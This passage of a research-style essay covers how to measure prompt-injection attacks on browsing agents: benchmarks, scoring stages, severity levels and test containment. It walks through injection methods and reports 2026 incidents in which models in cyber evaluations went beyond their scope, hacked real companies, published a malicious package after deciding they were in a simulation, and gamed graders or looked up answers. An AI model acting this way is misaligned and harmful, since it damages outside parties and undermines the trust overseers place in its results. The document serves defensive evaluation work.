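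AdvAgent assumes an attacker who can see the agent's responses and learn from them. This assumption may affect a score more than the others do, judging by the large rise in successful attacks under the BrowseSafe++ search. It is realistic for any product the attacker can install.

### What the product permits

The suites above mainly test whether a model follows an attacker's instructions. Other tests start from a successful injection and check what the product then lets the agent do. The two kinds of test call for different repairs. A developer can retrain a model that is too easily misled, but if the browser gives the agent access to every open page, even a rare successful attack may expose all of them.

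Roesner and Kohlbrenner took this approach in their study of seven agentic browsers: Brave Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet. They tested each by hand on a Mac in late January and early February 2026, and tested Atlas with and without its Agent Mode. Their test pages sat on two domains, so that a page from one could embed a frame from the other. Different pages said that a fictional Alice liked different animals, so an agent's answer about Alice showed which pages it had read.

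Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested which frames, tabs and hidden elements each agent reads. They also tested whether it reads what the user has typed, whether it types into pages itself on instructions from the user or the page, and whether information passes between tabs through its chat history. They recorded what each agent did, which is not always what it could do. A refusal might come from the software's design or only from the model's training, and a different wording might overcome a refusal that comes only from training.

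Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the capabilities that a cross-site attack requires. Each read frames from another site and could type into a page when the user asked, so a successful injection could take data from one site and enter it on another. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome also read password fields that the screen shows as dots. Claude for Chrome could run its own JavaScript inside pages, including frames from other sites. Brave, Edge and Firefox did not read frames or type into pages, but Edge freely read several tabs from different sites.

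Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated working data theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode. In one attack, an outer page stole data from a frame inside it. In another, a frame stole data from the page around it, as a malicious advertisement might. Their injections were deliberately simple. In the basic test of whether agents follow a page's instructions, the user's own prompt told the agent to follow them. Atlas complied, while Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini refused. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection. The study did lack one, but that objection doesn't address its finding about permissions, which holds for any injection that works.

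The demonstrated theft from a frame also requires the sensitive site to let other pages frame it and to allow the user's login cookies there, which many sites don't. Theft by an advertisement doesn't depend on these conditions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed Claude for Chrome acting on another site, but they asked it to do so directly instead of planting an injection. Atlas has been withdrawn, so the results are not a ranking of the products on sale in late 2026.

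Atlas, Gemini and Comet drew on earlier chats when answering later questions, so a false statement that the agent read on one site could reappear as fact, even without an injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a phishing page with a false telephone number for the user's bank. A test suite that counts only hijacked clicks would miss this weakness.

Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively, and Anthropic did not reply. The paper lists Perplexity among the companies that had not answered, but according to a University of Washington news report, Perplexity declined the findings. The news report also notes that Firefox AI Mode was the least risky product and the most limited, and that gifts from Microsoft, whose browser was in the study, paid for part of the research. On the study's website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise particular caution with Claude for Chrome because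 of what a browser extension can do.

A developer can change an agent's permissions without changing the model. In their study of the same-origin policy, Wang and colleagues added a program to BrowserOS that enforces the policy on the agent. Violations on their benchmark fell to zero, an improvement that a test of the model alone would not have shown. The agent ran 2% to 6% slower, but its performance on ordinary tasks did not change significantly.

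### A checklist for writing a threat model

Going through the system one part at a time helps a tester find permissions they might otherwise overlook. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) divides an agentic browser into four trust zones: the agent's conversation and local data, the outside servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the wider internet. A threat model should cover what the attacker can read or write in each zone. The questions below do this for the forum example.

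1. Who is the attacker, and why does this person need the agent? A forum member who cannot change other members' settings.
2. What can the attacker write, and exactly where? Plain text in a comment on the thread, with no buttons or hidden markup.
3. What does the attacker know about the user's task? That people often ask for summaries of long threads, but not how this user will word the request.
4. What does the attacker know about the agent? Which product it is, and how a private copy responds to as many as 50 trial comments.
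5. What does the attacker want? The user's display changed from light to dark.
6. What does the user do? Asks for a summary and doesn't watch the agent work.
7. What can the agent reach, and which safeguards are on? The user's forum account and no other site, with the product's default confirmation prompts.

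## What counts as a meaningful failure?

Suppose the agent in the forum example reads the stranger's comment, opens the account settings and then returns to the thread without changing the display. One tester might record a successful attack because the comment led the agent to open a page its user never asked for, while another might record a failed attack because the display is still light. Both would be accurate about what happened, but they would report different attack success rates for the same agent.

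### A ladder of outcomes

An attack can stop at any of five stages, and each is evidence of something different.

1. The agent reads the attack. The comment enters the model's input, which shows only that the tester delivered it. If this never happens, a failed attack is no evidence of resistance.
2. The agent mentions the attack. Its reasoning or its reply refers to the comment. The model has registered the text, but it may be warning the user or preparing to comply.
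3. The agent takes a first step. It opens the settings page because the comment told it to. The attacker now has some influence over what the agent does, though nothing has changed for the user yet.
4. The agent completes the attacker's goal. The display changes to dark, which shows that the agent followed the attack and had the ability to finish it.
5. The effect lasts. The display is still dark when the agent stops, so the user has to notice the change and repair it.

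Agents do not always pass through these stages in order. When Huang and colleagues put the attack in ordinary page content, Claude Sonnet 5.5 never clicked the planted button or link, yet it met the attacker's goal in 2.2% of runs. A tester who stopped checking when no click appeared would have missed those cases.

### WASP's two scores

Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, scored the third and fourth stages separately in *WASP* (2025). They used self-hosted copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers store code and discuss problems in posts called issues. The attacker can write posts, issues and comments, but can't change a page's layout, add pop-ups or edit other people's writing.

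Some earlier tests counted an attack as successful if the agent printed a set phrase. Evtimov and colleagues objected that this doesn't show an attacker could do any damage. They chose 21 attacker goals with a definite result on the site, 12 on GitLab and nine on Reddit, and checked that each was achievable. The goals include deleting the user's project, adding the attacker's login key, changing the account's email address and downvoting a post. They combined each goal with two easy user tasks, such as commenting on an issue or upvoting a post, and two styles of injection, for a total of 84 attacks (21 × 2 × 2) per agent configuration.

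A program assigns the end-to-end score by checking whether the site's final state meets a rule for the attacker's goal. GPT-4o assigns the intermediate score based on whether the agent's reasoning and actions show that the attack diverted it from the user's task. Across 13 configurations, agents began to follow the attack in 16% to 86% of cases and completed it in 0% to 17%. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rate on both scores, beginning to follow 72 of 84 attacks and completing 14. Newer models have since replaced all those in the study.

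Two of GPT-4o's runs show the difference between the intermediate and end-to-end scores. In one, the user asked the agent to upvote a Reddit post. The agent clicked a planted link to the account settings, replaced the user's email address with the attacker's, saved the change and stopped. In the other, the user asked for a comment on a GitLab issue, and the attacker wanted the user's profile made public. The agent opened the profile settings but didn't change them, then tried to return to its task. By then it had lost the address of the issue, so it never posted the comment. Both runs count as successful attacks under the intermediate score, but only the first does under the end-to-end score.

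The choice of score can also change which attack looks most dangerous. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, injections that hid the instruction inside a link's address diverted the agent in 81% of cases but never achieved the attacker's goal. Plain-text injections diverted it in 26% of cases but achieved the goal in 7%. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that an agent working from screenshots may click a link without seeing its whole address and miss the rest of the instruction.

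They concluded that attacks went unfinished more because the agents lacked ability than because the attacks were weak, and called this "security through incompetence". Part of the evidence comes from 21 attacks on GPT-4o in which they labelled the agent's actions by hand. In nearly half, the agent's first action after meeting the injection served the attacker. Later it often clicked on irrelevant things, even when its reasoning still aimed at the attacker's goal. The agents were also poor at ordinary work, completing between 2% and 21% of WebArena's tasks on the same two sites. Incompetence does not explain every unfinished attack, though, because in some of the labelled runs the agent went back to the user's task.

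### Whether better agents finish more attacks

If Evtimov and colleagues were right, a more capable agent that is just as easy to mislead should complete more attacks. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to check this by testing computer-use agents, which operate a whole desktop including its browser. The attacker writes instructions in a forum post, a chat message or a shared document, which might lead the agent to delete a file on the user's own computer or send it to the attacker. Nine user tasks, 24 attacker goals and four combinations of wording make 864 cases.

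Liao and colleagues report an attempt rate, judged by GPT-4o, alongside the attack success rate. Both rates count a test case if the attempt or success occurs in at least one of three runs. In most of their tests, the agent starts on the page that contains the attack, because GPT-4o often failed to find that page in early trials. In this setup, GPT-4o attempted 92.5% of the attacks and completed 66.2%. OpenAI's Operator, the most resistant agent in these tests, attempted 14.1% and completed 7.6%.

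In a later version of the paper, Liao and colleagues tested newer agents, giving successive Claude models the same 50 tasks. This time the agent had to find the page itself, and the researchers sorted the outcomes by hand.

| Outcome | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reached the attack | 15 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Tried to carry it out and failed | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
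| Ignored it | 3 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Detected and avoided it | 0 | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| Completed it | 25 | 24 | 38 | 25 |
| Runs counted | 50 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 48% | 83% | 50% |

The first two rows are failures of ability, and their combined total falls from 22 runs to 17, then 3, then none. Opus 4.5 could find the page and do what the attacker wanted, and its attack success rate rose to 83%, as the WASP result would suggest. Opus 4.6 was at least as able, but in half of the runs it recognised the attack and kept to the user's task. Its attack success rate was 50%, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but for a different reason. Greater ability alone would probably have raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, whereas Opus 4.6 had no failures of ability left to overcome.

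Liao and colleagues chose the 50 tasks because attacks on them had worked best against earlier agents, so these percentages are not estimates for a typical attack. Newer models have since replaced all four in the table. The table omits Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 60% of the attacks, because its published breakdown accounts for only 47 of 50 runs.

Operator's results also depend on an assumption about its user. It completed five of the 50 attacks. Its safety check or a request for permission interrupted another 33, and Liao and colleagues assumed that the user would then stop the attack. When they instead let the agent proceed past every interruption, it completed 21, so a user who approves everything would be harmed much more often than an attentive one.

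Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* that WASP's original attacks no longer succeed against recent models. They also found a problem at the first stage of the ladder. One of WASP's user tasks is to post a fixed comment on an issue, which an agent can do without reading the description that contains the attack. They made the comment depend on the description, gave the issues less suspicious titles and strengthened the injections. The new attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in 17% of cases (±8 percentage points). With no attack present, the agent completed every user task.

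Huang and colleagues' REEF results for newer models resemble those for Opus 4.6. For every type of web attack, GPT-6.1 Sol clicked on planted content at most 5.4% of the time and met the attacker's goal at most 0.5% of the time. Incompetence can't explain these low rates, because the model completed 78.4% of ordinary tasks without an attack, the highest share of the eight models. When the attacker instead added text to the user's own request, 32.5% of attacks succeeded, and these account for almost all of the overall attack success rate of 9.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol resisted the web attacks in this suite well, but its overall score also counts attacks that require editing the user's request.

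WASP results are easy to misread when the stage of the attack being scored isn't stated. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) conservatively counts diversion alone as a successful attack. On the original suite, o1's attack success rate is 86% by that rule and 17% by the end-to-end rule. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) list an attack success rate of 25.5% for an ordinary browser agent on WASP, but they don't specify in their overview which score this is. It would be worse than any configuration's overall score in the original study if it is an end-to-end figure, but among the best if it is an intermediate one.

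### Harm that the attacker's goal does not cover

An agent can fail its user even when the attacker gets nothing. In WASP, GPT-4o-mini had a perfect end-to-end security score in one software set-up because it completed none of the attacks, but it also completed only 29.8% of the users' very simple tasks. In another set-up, it completed 75.0% of them under attack. Without a score for the first set-up with no attack present, we can't tell how much of the difference the attacks caused.

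A successful attack is harder for a user to notice when the agent also completes the assigned task. In the 50-task experiment, this happened every time an attack succeeded against Operator or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A user who looked only at the finished work would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

Partial attacks can do damage too. One attacker goal in WASP is to give a stranger long-term access to a project and then start exporting it. If the agent grants the access but can't find the export button, a verifier that requires both steps will record a failed attack, even though the stranger can now get into the project. Another goal is to put the title of the user's latest private message into a web address and open it, which sends the title to whoever runs that site. An agent that picks the wrong message fails at the attacker's exact goal but still leaks something private.

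An attacker may also get a harmful result without making the agent do anything outside its task. Chow and colleagues separate hijacking, in which planted text introduces new actions, from manipulating the outcome, in which it changes the result of the action the user requested. In their example of manipulation, a seller's text persuades an agent to buy a counterfeit instead of the genuine product. Their defence fixes the agent's program before the agent reads any web content. This is meant to stop hijacking, and they leave manipulation of the outcome out of scope.

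Nikolić and colleagues found the same gap in their defence, which hides untrusted text from the agent and lets a second model answer restricted questions about it, such as whether a certain project is the one the user named. An attacker could plant a project that the second model mistakes for the right one, and the agent would then invite the right colleague to the wrong project. A verifier that looks only for forbidden actions would miss this, so the user's verifier has to check the details of the result, including which product or project it involves.

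Finally, a safeguard can harm users by raising false alarms. *WARD* (2026) compares guard models, which watch an agent and flag suspected attacks, on 802 ordinary WebArena tasks. One existing guard, WebAgentGuard-8b, had a false positive rate of 13.12% over 7,605 steps with an agent based on GPT-4o, and the agent's performance fell by 7.88%. *WARD* reports 0.25% on both measures for the larger version of its own guard. If false alarms occurred independently at 13.12% per step, a ten-step task would have a 75% chance of at least one (1 − 0.8688¹⁰). The measured loss was much smaller, so many alarms must have fallen in the same tasks or done little damage. Users who see that many warnings may still start to approve everything, which would return them to Operator's 21 successful attacks out of 50.

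### One REEF case from reset to verdict

REEF, Huang and colleagues' test suite, uses separate verifiers for the user's goal, the attacker's goal and recovery. Its nine resettable sites imitate Coursera, Facebook, GitHub, Headspace, JD.com, Skyscanner, Slack, Walmart and YouTube. The 326 malicious objectives range from opening a particular page to publishing content, changing account settings and completing transactions. About a third require at least ten actions, so an agent can easily start an attack without finishing it. Combining the objectives with user tasks and ways of delivering the attack produces 8,316 cases.

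Suppose that, on the Slack copy, the user asks the agent to post a meeting time in a channel, and an attacker wants it to change the account's display name. Before anything runs, the software checks that the site supports both actions, that every person and channel named in the case exists, and that the site offers the chosen injection point. It rejects the case if any check fails.

The software then clears the browser's stored data and reloads the site to restore its original state. The attacker's verifier must return false at this point, which confirms that no earlier run left the attacker's chosen name in place.

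A few steps into the run, a notice with a button appears beside the channel, and the software records whether the agent clicks it. A click leads to the profile page, where a second piece of planted text contains an instruction to change the name. Suppose the agent changes the name, returns to the channel, posts the meeting time and stops. The user's verifier returns true because the message was posted. The attacker's verifier also returns true because the name changed during the run and is still changed at the end. The recovery verifier returns false because nobody has restored the old name. The run therefore counts as both a completed user task and a successful attack.

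If the agent had noticed the mistake and restored the name before stopping, the recovery verifier would have returned true and the attack would not have counted towards the attack success rate. Huang and colleagues call this a near miss, and their attacking program, ANGLER, uses near misses to improve later attacks. If the agent had clicked the button but never changed the name, only the record of the click would have shown that it hadn't ignored the notice. Such runs are common. Across the eight models, agents clicked on planted pop-ups 52.4% of the time, but pop-up attacks achieved their goal 17.1% of the time.

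A tester can reasonably discount an attack that changes a display name if the agent later restores it. But if an attack sends a message or leaks private data, someone may read it before the agent deletes it. A tester should count these attacks as successful once the message is sent or the data leaks, whatever the site's final state. REEF also prevents agents from leaving the site they start on, so it can't measure theft that carries data from one site to another.

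### Three ways to judge a run

A verifier that checks the site's state provides the strongest evidence that a particular change occurred, but it detects only what its author specified. Liao and colleagues name exact files in their attacks because a vague instruction to delete a file would be too hard to check. If an agent deletes a different file by mistake, a verifier that checks only the named one will record no harm.

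State verifiers can also count an accident as a successful attack. In one of WASP's combinations, the user wants a post upvoted and the attacker wants a post downvoted, so a mistaken click could satisfy the attacker's rule even if the agent never followed the planted text. Testers can estimate how often this happens by running the same user tasks without an attack and counting how often the attacker's verifier still returns true.

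An easier check is to search the output for a marker string. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) uses a test in which each injection asks for a "witness word" that almost certainly appears if the model obeys and almost never appears otherwise. This works reasonably well for a model that only writes text. But a browsing agent may quote the word while warning its user about the attack, which a simple search would count as obedience. It may also change an account setting without writing the word. Markers are more useful for detecting leaks. If a tester fills a private page with distinctive invented data and later finds it in a message to another site, that is good evidence of a leak, although an agent that paraphrases the data could avoid detection.

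A language model acting as judge can recognise a first step the tester did not anticipate. WASP's judge chooses between three verdicts: compromised, not compromised, and outright refusal. WASP instructs it not to count an agent as compromised merely for being confused or returning to a site's home page. These distinctions are difficult to write as rules about a site's state. But the judge relies partly on the agent's written reasoning, and an agent can follow an attack without explaining itself. Planted text can also mislead a judge as well as an agent, so Liao and colleagues use a judge to measure attempts but not to decide whether an attack succeeded.

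Each method therefore suits different stages of the ladder. Site-state verifiers can confirm that a goal was completed or that an effect lasted, and a log of clicks can confirm many first steps. A language model can look for mentions and less obvious attempts, if people check a sample of its verdicts against the transcripts.

### How serious was the harm?

Two attacks may both reach their goals but have very different consequences. Evtimov and colleagues sort WASP's goals by type of violation, such as data destruction, gaining access and harassment. Liao and colleagues use three traditional categories from computer security: confidentiality (keeping data private), integrity (keeping it accurate and unaltered) and availability (keeping systems working). Both schemes describe the kind of harm but not its size, so deleting a shopping list and deleting a business archive would both count as data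 destruction.

Evaluators can estimate the size of a failure by asking whether the user can reverse its effect, how many people it affects, and what access the attacker gains. The goals in these suites and in CAISI's five-task experiment can be placed on a four-level scale.

| Level | Effect | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy to reverse, and affects only the user | Changing the forum display to dark |
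| 2 | Affects another person or can't be fully withdrawn, but exposes nothing private | Sending a harmless email to a stranger, posting an insulting comment |
| 3 | Exposes some private data or destroys something the user values | Revealing the title of a private message, deleting a project |
| 4 | Gives the attacker lasting access or control, affects many people, or takes or destroys a large amount of data | Adding the attacker's login key, running a malicious program, sending phishing emails to everyone the user is meeting that day, stealing files and demanding a ransom |

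An attack should take the highest level that any of the three answers justifies. A login key belongs at level 4 because the attacker can use it until someone notices, even though it affects only one account at first and a user can remove it in a few seconds. The level also depends on the account. Deleting a test project that has a backup might belong at level 1, so testers should describe what the simulated user stands to lose.

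A single average attack success rate hides differences in severity. Suppose a suite contains 50 attacks that try to make an agent send a stray email and 50 that try to steal the user's files. Agent E sends the email in 20 cases and never gives up the files, so its attack success rate is 20%. Agent F sends the email in two cases and gives up the files in eight, so its rate is 10%. By this measure, F is twice as safe as E, but most people would much rather have an agent send 20 stray emails than give up their files eight times.

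Liao and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 66.2% of the time on average, but this figure poorly describes the results for individual types of attack. On the forum and the file-sharing site, attacks on the integrity of the user's data succeeded more than 90% of the time, while attempts to steal files never succeeded. In the chat program, where sending a file is easier, theft succeeded 30% of the time. The average also doesn't show that GPT-4o attempted the theft in 73% of cases on the file-sharing site and 88% on the forum. Those attempts failed because the agent wasn't able to complete them, and a more capable agent might have completed many.

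A tester also cannot assume that an agent's response to a mild attack predicts its response to a serious one. Liao and colleagues found that agents were more likely to harm files with ordinary names than files whose names marked them as important to the operating system. They varied only the names, not the contents. An agent that readily deletes file.txt may hesitate to delete a file that controls who can log in.

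It is better to publish, for each severity level, how many attacks the testers tried and how many reached each stage than to combine the results into a severity-weighted average. Weighting would improve on a plain average, but someone would have to decide how many stray emails equal one stolen file, and a reader who disagreed could not recover the original results. If an agent took the first step in 40 of 50 level-4 attacks and completed none, the separate counts would show this and give its developer a reason to investigate before giving it a more capable model.

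## How can a test be realistic without harming real people or sites?

Developers most need to measure severe attacks, such as stealing files or giving a stranger control of an account, but testers can't try those on real people. Even the mild attack in the forum example, if posted on a live forum, could switch the display to dark for any member whose agent read the thread. Testers can avoid such harm by building copies of websites, altering real pages before they reach the agent, or using the open web under tight restrictions.

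### Copies of real sites

Most of the suites described so far run on copies that the testers host, such as those derived from WebArena or REEF's resettable sites. Testers can make attacks on these copies as destructive as they like, because nobody needs a project that the agent deletes. Other laboratories can also repeat the run later on the same pages.

But a copy always leaves something out. TRAP's results suggest that if a copy has buttons where the real site has only links, attacks may succeed far more often on the copy than they would on the real site, and the tester can't tell this from the score. Measuring data theft from one site to another also requires hosting several copies together.

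*IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often restrict an agent to a list of approved domains, so the agent can't open a test suite's copies of sites. If the tester adds the copies to the list, they are no longer testing the configuration the company uses. The paper argues that this invalidates the test. That seems too strong, since a tester could make an approved domain name lead to a copy inside the test network. But someone would first have to copy the company's own wiki or help pages, which no general-purpose suite contains.

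### Altering real pages on their way to the agent

A proxy is a program that relays traffic between a browser and the internet. IPI-proxy, released in May 2026, uses one to add attacks to real pages. When the agent requests a page from an approved site, the proxy forwards the request unchanged and the site returns its usual page. The proxy then checks that the address matches a pattern set by the tester, that the response is HTML, and that the session has not reached its injection limit. If all three conditions are met, it inserts an attack and passes the page to the agent. The attack appears to come from the approved site, but other visitors to the site never see it.

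The tester can vary the attack's text, its format and its position in the page. The text comes from a library of 820 attacks that Chen and colleagues collected from six published sources, including AgentDojo and WASP. The proxy can present it as an HTML comment, an invisible block or an ordinary-looking paragraph, and can insert it at any of six positions, which makes 820 × 3 × 6 = 14,760 combinations. By changing one setting at a time, a tester could find out, for example, whether an agent that ignores hidden text follows the same instruction in a visible paragraph.

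Some of these combinations don't fit the attacker Chen and colleagues assume, who writes in a comment field, edits a wiki or controls a third-party widget. The six positions include the page's header and the inside of a script, where someone who can post only plain text could not write. The proxy can write anywhere, so the tester has to limit it to what the threat model allows.

To detect data theft, the tester uses attacks that tell the agent to send information to an address the tester controls. A separate program, the tracker, records every request that reaches this address. It needs no access to the agent's internals, and a request containing the targeted data is strong evidence that the attack worked. The absence of a request is weaker evidence that the attack failed. If the company's network blocks everything outside the approved list, the request won't arrive even when the agent obeys,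 so the tester has to add the tracker to that list. The tracker also misses attacks that only change something on the site, such as the forum's display setting, so these need a separate verifier.

Chen and colleagues describe the software but report no test results, such as attack success rates for agents, so their paper doesn't show whether scores obtained through the proxy differ from scores on copies. To find out, researchers could run the same agent, tasks and attacks on a real site through the proxy and on a copy of that site. The proxy alters only HTML. Many sites load their comments separately, in a data format called JSON, and on those sites the proxy may be unable to put an attack exactly where a real comment would appear. Chen and colleagues leave JSON, PDFs and text in images for future work.

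The proxy keeps the attack text from the site's other visitors, but it alters only what the agent receives, so the agent can still damage the site. If an attack leads the agent to delete a wiki page, the request goes through and the real wiki loses the page. A tester could block every request that might change the site, but then no such attack could succeed. The method therefore works best for attacks that try to extract invented data, or to make changes that the tester can undo in a test account.

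### The open web

Only the open web has real advertisements, working search engines and pages that change from day to day. But because the pages change, two testers may not see the same ones. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions there may also contact someone who never agreed to take part in the test.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner reduced these risks by testing commercial browsers on pages they had written themselves. This works well for learning what an agent can read and where it can type. More destructive attacks need more protection, because a mistake could take the agent off the tester's pages.

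Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities for their developers, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled internet access is sometimes essential to a realistic test because real attackers use the internet. This argument is weaker for prompt injection, because the tester can own the page that contains the attack, the user's account and the destination for stolen data.

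### The evaluation incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show what can go wrong when a test is not properly contained. They happened in cyber evaluations, which measure a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into a simulated system, rather than in red-teaming of web-browsing agents. They do not show how often a browsing agent would harm outsiders, because the testers had told the models to attack something. But testers could make the same setup mistakes in browser red-teaming, where an attack succeeds when the agent does something harmful.

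Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review the company began after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

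Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had supplied the test environment. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for its target. When Claude found real systems, it generally treated them as part of the exercise.

Irregular adds that it had given a fictional company a name that matched a real domain. Its staff normally check for this, but the domain was little known and they missed it. The instructions did include the simulated target's addresses on the internal network, but giving a model the right address doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere.

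Irregular traces all the developers' disclosures to a single evaluation scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes three scenarios and mentions a matching name in only one. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because better name checks would have prevented only some of the harm, while a network that was really closed would have prevented all three of Anthropic's incidents.

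Meta had a similar incident with its model Muse Spark 1.1. In *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, Griffin and Metz quote a Meta spokesperson who blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model internet access. Meta learned of the breach only when Irregular told it.

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during another of Irregular's tests. Here too, a fictional company shared its name with a real one, and internet access was on by mistake. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had no need to announce the incidents because its safety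 checks had worked and Gemini had stopped itself. But Gemini stopped only after it had entered the systems, which suggests some restraint in the model but does not show that the test was adequately contained.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Incident Report*, published in August, covers an evaluation in which testers deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download tools. They also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 of the 122. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

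AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and says it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. An error in some prompts also led agents to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended scope. The error can't fully explain what happened, because agents also exceeded the scope in some runs with correct instructions.

### Requirements for a contained test

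Six precautions follow from these cases and from the way browser tests work.

1. Reset everything before each run, so that a leftover change can't count as a new success. In the AISI evaluation, an agent left accounts and other material on GitHub, the public code-hosting site, and later agents found and used them. Resetting AISI's own machines could not have removed these. A browser test must also clear the agent's chat history and stored data.
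2. Use synthetic accounts and data, so that a successful attack exposes only invented information. Names need checking as well. Irregular now recommends repeating the check before each run because people constantly register new domains.
3. Block outbound traffic by default, then allow only the connections that the test requires. Testers should try to reach the internet from inside the environment before they start. Anthropic says that careful checks of this kind could have revealed its problem sooner. Most commercial agents need a connection to the servers that run their model, so the tester has to allow that one. If the vendor also runs the browser on its own servers, a block on the tester's network won't contain it.
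4. Write down the scope, including which sites and accounts the agent may touch and who is responsible for each safeguard. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. In a browser test, however, a prompt that tells the agent to stay on certain sites might also help it resist the attack. The testers should therefore agree the scope among themselves and enforce it through the network, adding it to the prompt only if the finished product's prompt will contain it too.
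5. Make sure that a person can stop the run and will know when to do so. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its security alert, but the unauthorised behaviour had begun three days before. Its general security monitoring raised the alert, since it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live. A browsing agent can send a message in seconds, so a stop button can't replace the network block.
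6. Keep full logs of network traffic as well as the agent's actions and reasoning. Anthropic was able to find incidents from April in July because it had kept the transcripts. Irregular found monitoring difficult because a log of a hacking test is full of suspicious activity. A browser test offers a simpler alarm, which is any request to an address outside the suite.

US government agencies have since given similar advice. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published on 16 October 2026. They include single-use infrastructure, strict lists of permitted network connections, and a risk assessment before each evaluation.

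The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and they count a prompt injection as an instruction. If text planted for a browser test led an agent to damage a real site, the event might therefore fall outside the definition. Testers should record and disclose it anyway, since the harm to the site's owner would be the same.

### Agents that look up the answers

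Blocking the internet also protects the accuracy of the results. In a November 2025 write-up on cheating in evaluations, CAISI calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information it wasn't meant to have and wouldn't have in the realistic setting. Unlike having seen the answers in training, this can happen with a benchmark newer than the model, because the agent finds the answer during the test.

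CAISI used a language model to search its old evaluation transcripts for cheating, and people checked the successful cases. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, GPT-5 found answers in online write-ups in three cases and o3 in one. On a set of 498 software repairs, o3 looked up a later version of the code in two cases and saw how someone had fixed the problem. CAISI had allowed internet access during the repairs so that agents could install the software they needed, much as AISI later did. These models are now old, and CAISI warns that its search may have missed some cases.

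Successful cheating was rare in most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. Every model in one comparison tried to guess at least one Cybench answer without solving the challenge, and none succeeded. Cutting off the internet doesn't remove every opportunity to cheat. CAISI once left an answer in a configuration file, and agents found it.

An agent that looks things up during a hostile test could distort the results in two ways. If it finds the answer to an ordinary task, its benign success rate will be too high. It might also find a public description of the suite that includes the text of the attacks, then recognise the planted instruction and avoid it, which would make the attack success rate too low. The risk is greatest on the open web and with published attacks, such as those in IPI-proxy's library. CAISI's examples don't include this second kind of lookup, but a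 tester can check for it by searching the logs for visits to pages about the suite.

CAISI also describes "grader gaming", in which an agent passes the checking program without doing the intended task. On the software repairs, o4-mini passed the automatic tests in five cases with changes that would not have properly fixed the problem. In a browser test, the verifier for the user's task can also pass an agent that hasn't done the task if it doesn't check the details of the result.

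### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. The measured attack success rate will be too low if the agent is more careful on an obvious imitation than on a real site, and too high if it decides that nothing on the imitation matters and follows instructions it would otherwise refuse.

The cyber incidents show that models consider whether their surroundings are real and can get it wrong. In one of Anthropic's runs, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a malicious software package would be unacceptable if the internet connection was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the system date was in 2026 and partly because it didn't recognise the issuers of the sites' security certificates, although they were genuine. It published the package, which ran on 15 real systems.

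In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but continued. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that their actions had real effects, and describes the current evidence as mixed.

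These models were doing hacking exercises, and Anthropic had told its own models that they were in a simulation. The incidents therefore can't show how often a browsing agent notices that a shop or forum is a copy, or whether noticing makes it easier or harder to attack. A tester could measure this by running the same tasks and attacks on two versions of a site that differ only in how artificial they look. Searching transcripts for remarks about being tested takes less work, but it misses agents that never write down their suspicions. A clumsy injection might also cause an agent both to remark that it is being tested and to refuse the injected instruction, so comparing runs with and without such remarks would not show whether suspicion caused the refusal.

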